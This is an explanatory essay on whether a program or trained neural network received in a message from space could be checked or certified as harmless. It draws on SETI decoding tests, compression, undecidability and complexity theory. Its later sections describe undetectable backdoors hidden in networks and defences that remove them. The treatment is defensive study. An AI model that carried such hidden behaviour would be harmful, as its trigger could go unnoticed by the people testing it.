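Neither the program in the original message nor a second one hidden in a picture does anything until somebody runs it. The recipients could read the numbers, text and images without running any program. They would then have nothing to certify, but they might lose much of the content, depending on how the sender encoded it.

### How the same bits can be data or code

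Nothing in a string of bits marks it as data or as code. The byte 11000011, for example, is the number 195. Software that displays black-and-white photographs treats it as a light grey dot. Most desktop processors treat the same byte as an instruction to return from the current function if they reach it while running a program.

Some security researchers examine malicious programs without running them. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) describes eight ways of turning such programs into pictures so that image-recognition software can classify them. The simplest draws each of the first 50,176 bytes of a program as a grey dot in a 224-by-224 square. Anyone can look at the picture safely, because the software that draws it never runs the bytes as instructions.

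The reader's software determines whether a message is treated as data or as code. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) makes a similar point about meaning, which can vary between recipients. A sender can recommend an interpreter, but the recipients decide whether to use it.

This choice gives little protection if the recipients' own software is complicated. *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* argues that any sufficiently complex program for reading input behaves like a machine that runs the input. The photograph display is at the safe end of the scale, since each byte sets the brightness of one dot and can't change what the display does next. An interpreter for a Turing-complete language is at the other end, because the input determines nearly everything it does. Sassaman and colleagues recommend accepting only simple formats. LANGSEC's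 *The Tower of Babel* adds that the program checking the input should be no more powerful than the task requires. For instance, a program needs only a counter to check that the brackets in a message like CosmicOS pair up.

### Messages that people can read on paper

The SETI Decrypt Challenge shows how little software a message might need. In April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 zeros and ones on Twitter and Facebook, as a pretend message from a star about 50 light-years away. As Heller (2017) explains in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, the length is a clue:

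$$1{,}902{,}341 = 7 \times 359 \times 757.$$

All three factors are prime, so there are only six ways to arrange the bits in a rectangle more than one dot wide and more than one dot high. With rows of 359 dots, black for one and white for zero, seven pages appear one below another, each 757 dots high. A text editor is enough to display them. At 100 dots to the inch, each page measures about 9 by 19 centimetres and fits on an ordinary sheet of paper. The pages contain:

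1. a frame that marks the size of a page;
2. the numbers from 0 to 756 in binary;
3. the first 757 prime numbers;
4. a sine curve, with two numbers above it that stand for a length and a time;
5. a picture of the sender, with a height of 2.45 metres and a lifetime of 180 years;
6. a picture of the transmitter;
7. four astronomical bodies, with a distance and an age of 6 billion years.

The lengths are multiples of a tiny unit calculated from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. The reader can confirm the unit from page four, because the length given there is the signal's wavelength, which anyone who has received the signal already knows.

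The first solutions arrived the next day, and by the deadline in early June Heller had 66 correct ones. Two of the solvers were school pupils. About half of the correct solutions drew on public discussion and spoilers. Heller acknowledges that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, where sender and solvers share so much. Even shared culture does not guarantee success. When the astronomer Frank Drake sent a similar puzzle to nine fellow participants at a 1961 conference, he got only one answer.

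People can read more than pictures this way. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a test in which Busch wrote a message in an artificial language and Reddick tried to read it without knowing the design. Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper and a search-and-replace function. Part of the beginning of the message was missing, as it might be if astronomers found the signal midway through.

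Reddick first noticed two strings that were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often. She correctly took them to be opening and closing brackets. She then decoded the signs for "equal" and "not equal", followed by arithmetic, physical constants, atoms, and finally a description of the Sun and its planets. The task took about twelve hours, and the step from mathematics to physics was the hardest. The message included the quadratic formula, which Reddick could read as a statement about numbers without running anything.

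Busch was a planetary scientist and Reddick a physicist, so they shared much of their scientific education, and the test is weak evidence of how alien minds would manage. It does show that people can read a compact symbolic message without executing it. The message had roughly the same content as twelve images in a real transmission from 2002, which took about two and a half times as many bits.

Hippke and Learned use Heller's puzzle as their example of a message that is safe to study on paper. They advise that humanity send no code in its own messages, only material such as a plain-text encyclopedia, images and music in simple formats. Considerate senders elsewhere might reach the same conclusion.

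### What it costs to refuse a decompressor

Hippke and Learned object that a large message may be compressed, so that nobody can read even its pictures without running a decompressor. McConnell shows how much a sender could save by compressing a picture, using the Apollo 17 astronauts' "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth. It has 3,000 by 3,002 dots, with three bytes of colour for each. Lossless compression lets the recipient restore every dot exactly, while lossy compression discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. The last column assumes a link that carries 1,000 bits per second.

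| Version | Megabytes | Reduction | Transmission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 27 | none | 60 hours |
| Lossless | 12.9 | 2.1 times | 29 hours |
| Lossy, good quality | 1.1 | 25 times | 2.4 hours |
| Lossy, low quality | 0.408 | 66 times | 54 minutes |

A sender who avoids compression for the recipients' sake could therefore send only one picture of this size in the time otherwise needed for 66. But if the sender shrank the picture to about 600 dots wide, a fifth of the original width, the link could carry it uncompressed in the 2.4 hours that the good-quality version takes. The recipients would lose fine detail but could still see a planet with clouds and oceans.

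How much recipients lose by refusing all decompressors depends on how much of the message the sender compressed. McConnell suggests that a sender might mix compressed images with occasional uncompressed ones, which would stand out. A reader of his essay commented that recipients of such a message could skip the compressed part. But if the sender compressed everything except the primer, recipients would be left with only the primer.

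### Why compressed data look like noise

It is hard for the recipients to discover the decompression method from the data alone. Suppose, for example, that a sender reports the weather on a planet where each day's weather is independent of the day before.

| Weather | Share of days | Plain code | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
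| Snow | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

In the plain code, about 69% of the digits are zeros, and half of the pairs are 00. An analyst would quickly notice that something was going on. The compressed code gives common weather a short code, which reduces the average from 2 bits a day to 1.75. No code can do better on average, because 1.75 bits is also the amount of information in a day's weather by Claude Shannon's measure:

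$$\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac18\log_2 8+\tfrac18\log_2 8=1.75.$$

In the compressed stream, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. The code saves space by removing the regularities that an analyst would look for.

*The Physical Limits of Communication* (Lachmann, Newman and Moore, 2004) extended this result to radio waves and light. It showed that the transmission that carries the most information for a given amount of energy looks exactly like the thermal glow of a warm object to anyone who doesn't know the format. The paper doesn't describe a way to reach this limit. The result does imply that any signal astronomers recognise as artificial must be less than perfectly efficient in at least some part. A sender who wants strangers to notice and understand a message has to leave some regularity in it, most obviously in the primer.

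Recipients may therefore have a readable primer followed by a long stretch that looks random. Garrett warns that such a stretch could be compressed data, encrypted data or noise.

No algorithm can resolve this in every case. The shortest description of a string is the shortest program that prints it, and a string has a hidden regularity if that program is much shorter than the string itself. Suppose that an algorithm called FIND could return the length of the shortest program for any string. Then somebody could write a program that does the following:

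1. Go through all strings in order of length, applying FIND to each.
2. Print the first string whose shortest program has more than a million characters, and stop.

Such a string exists, because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million characters and each prints at most one string. But the new program is just FIND plus a few lines. If FIND takes up 100,000 characters, the new program has far fewer than a million, yet it prints a string that no program of up to a million characters can print. If FIND is longer, a higher limit leads to the same contradiction. So FIND can't exist. Neither can an algorithm that always finds the shortest program, because measuring the length of its answer would do what FIND does.

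Testing every program shorter than the data can't always settle whether the data has a regularity, because some of those programs run forever and no algorithm can always tell which. Finding a shorter program that reproduces the data proves that there is a regularity, but a failed search doesn't rule one out.

The theorem does not settle whether clever people could find the regularity in a particular message. But perfectly compressed data has no regularity left to find, so even FIND would not help. The recipients need some information about the compression method, and the obvious source is the sender's decompressor.

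### Reading the decompressor as text

Recipients can use a decompressor without running it, by studying its text, working out the method, and writing a decoder of their own. Suppose that they translate the sender's symbols and find this program:

1. If no data remain, stop.
2. Read a number *n* and a colour *c*.
3. Write *n* dots of colour *c*.
4. Go back to step 1.

The method replaces each run of identical dots with a count. "300 white, 4 black, 55 white" describes one row of 359 dots on a page like Heller's. Nobody could carry out billions of decompression steps by hand, as Hippke and Learned point out, but a four-line program can generate those steps, and the recipients only need to understand the four lines. They can then decompress the message on their own computer with their own code.

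Analysts would first work through a short piece of the data on paper, then describe the decoding method in ordinary mathematical language. Programmers who had never seen the sender's code could write a new decoder from that description. Translating the sender's code line by line would be much less safe, because the translation would reproduce anything the sender had hidden in it.

Suppose the original contains an extra instruction that takes effect only when a certain rare number appears in the data. The people who write the description may notice it and ask what it is for, but if they miss it, the new decoder won't contain it. The recipients also need to know only what their own program does, not everything the sender's program could do, which might be impossible to establish. If they misunderstand the method, they will probably get a garbled picture.

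The recipients can also add limits that the sender's program lacks. If the data specify 10^30 white dots, the sender's program would keep writing until it ran out of memory, but the recipients can make their own decoder stop at the edge of the page. Their decoder could still contain a bug that some unusual data would trigger. They could rule this out by proving the decoder correct, as Claude did for a version of zlib.

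The output is a good test of whether the recipients have understood the method. Most wrong decoders would turn compressed data into more noise, so a clear picture of a planet is strong evidence that the decoder is right. The test is better if the sender has included the same picture in both compressed and uncompressed form. But Garrett warns that AI systems trained on human languages and images may produce fluent, coherent decodings that misrepresent the signal. A decoder that recovers a picture by fixed arithmetic is less prone to this error than an AI system asked to interpret the data.

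The same approach works for some programs meant to be run. Physicists would recognise the law of gravity in McConnell's simulation of a planetary system, for instance. They could write their own version, using the sender's starting positions and velocities as plain numbers.

### The year it took to decode A Sign in Space

The recipients of the mock alien message sent from Mars in 2023 wrote their own decoder. The message contained no decompressor, only a header with clues to the method. The volunteers who extracted the data in ten days found an image of white dots on black, which they called the "starmap". Finding the image hidden in it took about another year.

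In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, Daniela de Paulis, the artist who directed the project, quotes the solver's description of the rule. The rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks of cells. If a block contains exactly one dot, that dot moves to the next corner anticlockwise. All other blocks stay as they are. In standard automata of this type, the block boundaries then shift by one cell in each direction, which lets dots travel across the grid. The grid has 625 dots at both the start and the end, and running the rule backwards restores the starmap. In the final picture, clusters of one, six, seven and eight dots stand for atoms of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

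The rule can be stated in three sentences, but it was hard to find. ESA reports hundreds of interpretations of the starmap, including translations into braille and Morse code, three-dimensional objects and origami. Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that Ken Chaffin, who had experimented with cellular automata as an amateur for decades, suspected one when he saw the image. He and his daughter still spent thousands of hours on the problem, and the organisers gave no hints. Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* confirms that the pair had interpreted the header correctly.

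The team had deliberately made the message complex, and some members predicted that decoding it could take weeks or even years. Heller designed his puzzle to be readable, and people solved it in a day. The two cases suggest that the sender's wish to be understood matters more to decoding than the amount of data. A year is a short delay for a message that might have travelled for decades, although a real one might take longer to decode or never be decoded at all.

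The Chaffins did not run a program written in the sender's language, but data and code are harder to separate here than in Heller's puzzle. Some cellular automata of this type can perform any computation, with patterns of dots acting as logic gates, so a starting image in one of them is a program. The Chaffins' simulator was safe because it could only move dots around a grid on a screen, whatever starting image the sender had chosen.

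### Programs that nobody can rewrite

Recipients can't rewrite a program they don't understand, and an alien program may be hard to understand because it is large or because its style is unfamiliar or deliberately confusing. Readers of McConnell's essay disagreed about how serious this would be. One, a scientific programmer for more than 13 years, had often struggled with colleagues' recent code and doubted that anyone could cope with an alien program. Another replied that analysts regularly work out what malicious software does without its source code, even when it was designed to prevent this, though it takes exceptional patience. Those analysts have an easier task because they know the processor and the habits of human programmers, but the recipients of a message might have thousands of people working on it for decades.

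A trained neural network consists of a short program and a long list of numbers, called weights, which the program multiplies and adds in a fixed order. The recipients could easily write their own version of the short program, but they would have to copy the weights exactly. Because the weights determine what the network does, the recipients would still be running the sender's program, even if they wrote all the code themselves. Printing a billion weights at 5,000 to a page would take 200,000 pages, and someone who read them all would probably still not know how the network behaves.

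A sender could even use a trained network as a decompressor, and recipients would then need it to see ordinary pictures. They might run it inside a strictly limited interpreter, like the one that releases a single picture, because a decompressor needs no contact with the outside world. An artificial intelligence meant for conversation would be of little use under such limits. Its value lies in answers that it computes only when asked, so recipients have to run it to get them.

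## Whether the barrier returns as cost on real, finite computers

The undecidability theorems assume unlimited memory, but recipients would run an alien intelligence on a real computer with limited memory. If the memory is fixed, an algorithm can in principle determine whether any program ever stops and whether it ever produces a forbidden output. The remaining question is how much computation this would take.

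### Why a finite computer must stop or repeat itself

Suppose a computer stores m bits in total, including its place in the program. It then has at most 2^m configurations. If it receives no input, each configuration determines the next, so after 2^m steps it has stopped or begun to repeat itself. Evans concludes that simulating the computer for that many steps solves the halting problem for it. Checking for the forbidden output during the simulation also shows whether the program is harmful.

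Evans gives the example of a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory. That is 16 × 1,024 × 8 = 131,072 bits, so the number of possible states is

$$2^{131{,}072}.$$

Evans says this number has 81 digits, but it has 39,457. Fewer than 270 bits of memory would be enough to reach 81 digits. The correction strengthens Evans's conclusion that nobody could carry out the simulation. A computer that had run a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^88 steps, which is the number of states 11 bytes of memory can have.

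The simulation takes very little memory, since a counter that can reach 2^131,072 fits in about another 16 kilobytes. The only real obstacle is time, and how much the recipients need depends on what they are checking.

| What the recipients check | A method that always works in principle | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| A program without input, for T steps | Run it | About T steps |
| A program with limited memory that keeps receiving input | Explore every configuration it can reach | PSPACE-complete |
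| A circuit or network that computes one output from one input | Try every input | NP-complete |

### A program that receives no input

If a program receives no input, the recipients can find out what it does in its first T steps by running it once for T steps. But that means running the program, so they depend on the interpreter to make the run safe.

No general method can predict the result much faster than running the program. Suppose a program called QUICK could determine in at most half a trillion steps, for every program and input, whether the forbidden output appears within a trillion steps. Someone could then adapt CONTRARY, the program from the proof about halting, so that it uses QUICK to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. CONTRARY would finish just after half a trillion steps, within the trillion-step limit, so QUICK's prediction would be wrong.

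This argument needs no assumption about memory. On a finite computer, then, prediction is possible, but any method that works on all programs requires a minimum amount of computation. Individual programs can still be much easier to predict, like the one that keeps adding 2 to an even number.

### A program that keeps receiving input

A program that exchanges messages with people or reads measurements can reach different configurations depending on its inputs. The recipients need to know whether *any* sequence of inputs, however long, leads to the forbidden output.

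A checker can determine by brute force whether a program with very little memory is harmless. Take a program with 30 bits of memory that reads one bit of input at each step. It has about a billion configurations, each with at most two successors. The checker marks the starting configuration, then its successors, then theirs, until it finds no new ones. The marks take up 128 megabytes. If none of the marked configurations produces the forbidden output, the program is harmless on every input, however long it runs. With 60 bits of memory, the marks would take up about 144 petabytes.

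The checker can save memory by taking more time, as Walter Savitch showed in 1970. To determine whether a program can get from configuration A to configuration B within 1,024 steps, it tries every possible halfway point C, checking whether the program can get from A to C within 512 steps and from C to B within another 512. It splits each half in the same way and reuses the memory from one half for the other. For Evans's 16-kilobyte computer, this takes 131,072 levels of halving, each of which has to store a configuration of 131,072 bits. The total is about 2 gigabytes, which a phone can provide, but the check would take far more than 2^131,072 steps.

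PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square. Savitch's method shows that checking a program with limited memory belongs to PSPACE, if the program's memory counts toward the size of the problem.

The checking problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it quickly. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can work out the winner using limited memory and produce the forbidden output if the first player wins. Anyone who could quickly check all programs of limited memory could therefore quickly solve Hex and every other problem in PSPACE.

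### A trained network as a message

A trained neural network usually avoids the halting problem because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. A network with a billion weights needs roughly two billion operations per output, whatever the input. The recipients know in advance that every calculation will finish, but they don't know which inputs lead to a forbidden output.

Even a small network has too many inputs to try. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots has 2^784 possible versions, or about 10^236. Finding a harmful one among them is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, where the problem is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.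 Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the possible groups.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP translates into it quickly. A standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" true. Such a formula is also a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations. If "true" is the forbidden output, deciding whether any input to the circuit is harmful is the same as solving SAT for that formula.

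Networks are at least as hard to check as circuits because an artificial neuron can do the work of a logic gate. Let a neuron receive two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if

$$1.5 - a - b > 0,$$

and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any circuit from gates of this kind, so a network can contain any circuit.

A single input that triggers harm proves that a network is harmful, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that would work for every harmless network. A similar asymmetry holds for programs in general.

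NP-completeness describes how the work of checking networks grows as they get larger. It does not establish that any particular network is hard to check. A proof can cover all inputs at once, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries did. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow describes NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because good tools now solve many practical cases of NP-complete problems. He adds in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people today rarely meet a problem too hard for these tools unless they go looking for one. A hostile sender might deliberately look for such a problem.

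How the recipients use a network can also make it harder to check. Many networks generate text one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the next input. If the recipients limit the length of the text, the whole run is a longer but still fixed calculation. If they let the network run indefinitely and store notes in a limited memory, they again have to check a program that keeps receiving input.

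### What the complexity results of 2026 change

These classes measure difficulty under the best possible algorithms, and in 2026 researchers found an unexpected one. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as

$$(x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot x \lor z \lor w).$$

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. This is the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about

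$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, apart from a smaller factor, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent still grows, but slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation by an internal Claude model. A simpler proof had appeared by late November, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

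The refutation removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis. One such result was that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network of n people takes exponential time. Fortnow points out that these results may still be true.

The refutation doesn't help the recipients check a program. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers people already use.

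Even a more practical version might not help with networks. The saving depends on the number of variables in the formula, and the usual way of translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with 1,000 input bits and a billion gates becomes a formula with about a billion variables. Trying all 2^1,000 inputs is already infeasible, and trying all the values of a billion variables would take far longer. Fortnow notes the same difficulty with other NP problems. For example, the new algorithm does not speed up finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

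The larger question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question was still open on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A reader of the post replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months.

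In November Anthropic proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes it as the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The proof shows that circuits using only addition and multiplication to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, must grow faster than any fixed power of n. It doesn't set a minimum on the computation needed to check a network, because a checker may use other operations.

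A practical proof that P equals NP would let the recipients quickly determine whether any input to a network triggers a forbidden output. They could also find, without the sender's help, any reasonably short proof that a program is harmless. But Fortnow warns that P could equal NP only through algorithms too slow for anyone to use. Existing tools could also work well on every case people care about even if P and NP are different.

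Defenders of the argument that no received program can be certified could answer the point about finite memory by claiming that no practical algorithm can check every program. The proof about QUICK supports this claim for programs that run for a long time without input. For networks, the claim depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. In either case, checking the particular program or network that arrived may still take little computation.

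### What testing can miss

The recipients could also test a network on a sample of inputs. If they choose a million at random from the kind they expect to use, and none produces the forbidden output, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of that kind would do so. A network whose output depends only on its input can't switch to bad behavior on a date after the test unless the date is part of the input.

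Such a test will probably miss a harmful input that is extremely rare or of a kind the testers left out. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of a network can hide behaviour in it that no feasible test will find.

Hidden behaviour does nothing until the right input arrives. On Earth, the person who planted it can supply that input or sell it to others. Senders many light-years away would have to rely on chance, on something likely to happen in ordinary use, or on another part of the message. Recipients can rule out the last of these by never giving the network anything else the sender wrote, but the other two are harder to rule out.

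### Removing behaviour without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that hidden behaviour can sometimes be removed without being detected. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In the debate about messages, this counts as disabling harm.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the last three digits, so that the numbers wrap around at 1,000. It gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. Somebody who wants to know 427 + 158 can proceed as follows:

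1. Choose a random number from 0 to 999, such as 861.
2. Ask the program for 427 + 861, which is 288 after wrapping around.
3. Ask it for 158 − 861, which is 297 after wrapping around.
4. Ask it for 288 + 297, which is 585.

The random number cancels out, so the result is correct if the program answers all three questions correctly. The chance of that is about 0.85³, or 61%. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is about 1%. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong. The program also almost never receives the question 427 + 158 itself, so a wrong answer planted there has little effect.

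Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to networks whose hidden behaviour an attacker has chosen. One of their methods corrects one output at a time and works when the correct output is close to a linear function of the inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant). For a given input, the method picks two random points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. A network that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs will probably be right at both points. The method then extends the straight line through those two outputs to estimate the output at the original input. It repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few bad estimates don't affect the result.

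The random points have to come from the whole range of inputs. An older defence, randomized smoothing, queries the network at points close to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the nearby points, which hardly affects the network's overall accuracy.

Their method needs no examples with known correct answers, and the number of queries doesn't increase with the number n of quantities in each input, whereas training a new linear model would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But the method loses precision. To guarantee an answer within a margin δ, the network must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all ordinary inputs, and the attacker can still choose the answer within δ. A refined version loses less precision and prevents an attacker from pushing the answers consistently in one direction, if the errors in the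 true data are not malicious.

Another method produces a complete clean network. It works when the correct answers are close to a sum of a few strong, simple patterns, as with a shallow decision tree, which reaches each answer after a few yes-or-no questions. Any accurate network must contain these patterns, whatever else the attacker has hidden in it. The method uses the attacker's network to identify the patterns, then measures their strength from independent data. The new network is therefore essentially the same whichever accurate network the attacker supplied.

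Both methods require the original network to be accurate on average, which users can check with a modest number of random examples. Their guarantees also hold only if the true relationship between inputs and answers has the right form and the attacker can't control it. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work for real networks.

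The recipients could meet these conditions for some networks. If a network predicted Earth's tides, they could compare its predictions with their own measurements, and they might know enough physics to describe the form of the answer. But they could also use those measurements to train their own network, so cleaning the alien one would be worthwhile only if it took fewer resources. The most valuable network would answer questions that nobody on Earth can. The recipients could not check its accuracy, and they might not know what form the correct answers take.

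Goldwasser and colleagues compare their work with a 2024 study by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, which in one respect is closer to this situation. In that study, the attacker also chooses the true relationship, and the defender has no independent examples of correct answers. But the input is random, so the attacker cannot choose it. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

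These methods are poorly suited to an intelligence meant for conversation. The user of the adding program can disguise a sum with a random number because a simple rule recovers the answer. Nobody knows a similar rule for recovering the answer to a question about, say, the senders' history from answers to randomly chosen questions.

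## What a guarantee could say about harm

Proofs, limits and repairs all depend on a written standard of good behaviour. So far, this report has treated harm as a forbidden output. A computer can check for a forbidden output, but people have to decide which outputs to forbid, and they may disagree.

### One program, several verdicts

Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner wants, or something the owner knowingly puts up with in return for something else.

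Rice's theorem concerns the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. That relation is also the same in all three cases, so a verdict that differs between them can't depend on it alone. The verdict also depends on who runs the program and what they agreed to, and it can depend on the equipment. A program that outputs a single 1 is harmless if the 1 switches on a lamp, but may be deadly if it opens a floodgate. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its engineers reused guidance software that had worked safely on Ariane 4.

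Anyone who proves a theorem about harmful programs must first stipulate what counts as harm. Evans defines a virus as a program that copies its own code into another program, and notes that the proof can leave the "tricky issues" of defining malware unresolved. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly assume that some operation harms humans. Their proofs work for many definitions of harm but don't help anyone choose among them.

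An American court case shows how hard the choice can be. Enigma, a security software company, sued its competitor Malwarebytes for labelling Enigma's products "malicious" and "threats". A lower court dismissed the claim because it considered the labels mere opinions. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), where the majority held that whether software is malware is largely a question of objective fact. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment of the same name, the dissenting judge replied that the majority's examples of malware included adware, which often comes with free software and may show people more relevant advertisements with their consent.

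Even the majority's definition would be of little use for a message from space. It requires that somebody created the software intending to gain unauthorized access to a computer for a nefarious purpose. Any fact about intent is a fact about the author, and the recipients can't question the senders. It is also unclear whether the access would be unauthorized if the recipients built an interpreter and started the program themselves.

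Publishing the definition may not prevent misunderstandings either. Malwarebytes later argued that it had disclosed its criteria, so reasonable customers would not take the labels to mean malware. Tushnet (2024) reports in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* that the court disagreed. Scientists who certified a received program as "harmless" in a narrow technical sense could expect the public to take the word more broadly.

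### What a definition of harm needs

Philosophers have tried to define harm in general. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition that requires three things: a model of what causes what, a number *u* for how good each outcome is for the person concerned, and a default *d*, which is how well off that person could reasonably expect to be. An event harms someone if it, rather than some alternative, causes an outcome *o* instead of another outcome *o′*, and

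$$u(o) < d \quad\text{and}\quad u(o) < u(o').$$

Whether Evans's program harms a website funded by advertising depends on the default, even when the code, the causes and the money are the same. Suppose a visit is worth 1 to the website if its own advertisements appear and 0.6 if the program replaces them. The program makes the website worse off, so the second condition holds. If websites are entitled to have their pages shown unaltered, the default is 1 and the program harms the website. If people may display pages on their own computers however they like, the default is 0.6, so the first condition fails and there is no harm.

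Beckers and colleagues make the same point with the example of tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it identifies exactly what people disagree about. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default level of well-being, and also leaves the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who takes the default action of prescribing the standard medicine can still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction.

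A computer can check every possibility in a small model to determine whether an event caused harm. Harm in this sense is therefore decidable once people have supplied the model, the values and the default, but they can't get any of these from the program. The model must also match the world closely enough. On October 5, 1960, an American warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising Moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

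Smith (1985) uses this incident in *The Limits of Correctness* to argue that a proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its specification. Smith imagines a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification although the user wanted 2 and 7. If the user adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Anyone who lists forbidden harms faces the same difficulty, and may discover what the list left out only after it has happened.

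### A ladder of properties

Guarantees can differ in how much they cover. The table starts with properties of the program's run and ends with what people want to know before they read its output.

| Property | Decidable for all programs? | Provable for some? | Enforceable at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes | No | Yes | Yes, with a step limit |
| It stays within a stated amount of memory | Yes, in principle | Yes | Yes, by checking every address |
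| It outputs only an image of fixed size | No | Yes | Yes, if only the interpreter can release output |
| Its output is true | No for mathematics; otherwise not a property of the program | Yes for mathematics | For mathematics, by releasing only statements with valid proofs |
| Its output does no damage once people know it | Not a property of the program | No | Only for kinds of damage that someone has described exactly |

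Whether a program will stay within a stated amount of memory is decidable even on a computer with unlimited memory, as in the earlier case of a Turing machine limited to 500 cells of tape. But whether it will stay within *some* finite limit is undecidable, even for programs without input, because an algorithm that decided this could be used to solve the halting problem. If the algorithm found that a program would exceed every limit, we would know that the program never stops. Otherwise, we could run the program until it either stopped or repeated a configuration, in which case it would never stop.

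Finishing, memory use and image size are properties of a program on a particular machine, so a guarantee about them assumes that the hardware works as described. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this makes program verification impossible in principle, because a proof about an abstract program guarantees nothing about a physical computer. Paulson (2025) criticises this argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. The argument seems too strong, since the same reasoning would mean that nobody could calculate whether a bridge will stand. A proof is still useful when hardware can fail, though the risk of faults is a good reason to test the machine as well.

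Analyzing a program's code cannot always establish whether its output is true, because truth can depend on things outside the computer. Suppose a program prints "this star will explode within a century". A complete analysis of the code would establish that the program prints this sentence, but astronomers would have to study the star to find out whether it is true. Mathematical statements are an exception, provided the recipients have understood the notation. The interpreter could require a proof with every statement and release only the statements whose proofs a sound verifier accepts.

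Even true, verified statements can do damage. A reader of Schneier's 2018 post on malware from space pointed out that well-meaning aliens might send us answers to hard problems, such as how to find the prime factors of large numbers, and so break the codes that protect communication and trade. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them together. Whether the answer did any damage would depend on which codes people were using at the time. Another reader suggested that instructions for making gunpowder, which are now available in libraries, could have ruined the Roman Empire.

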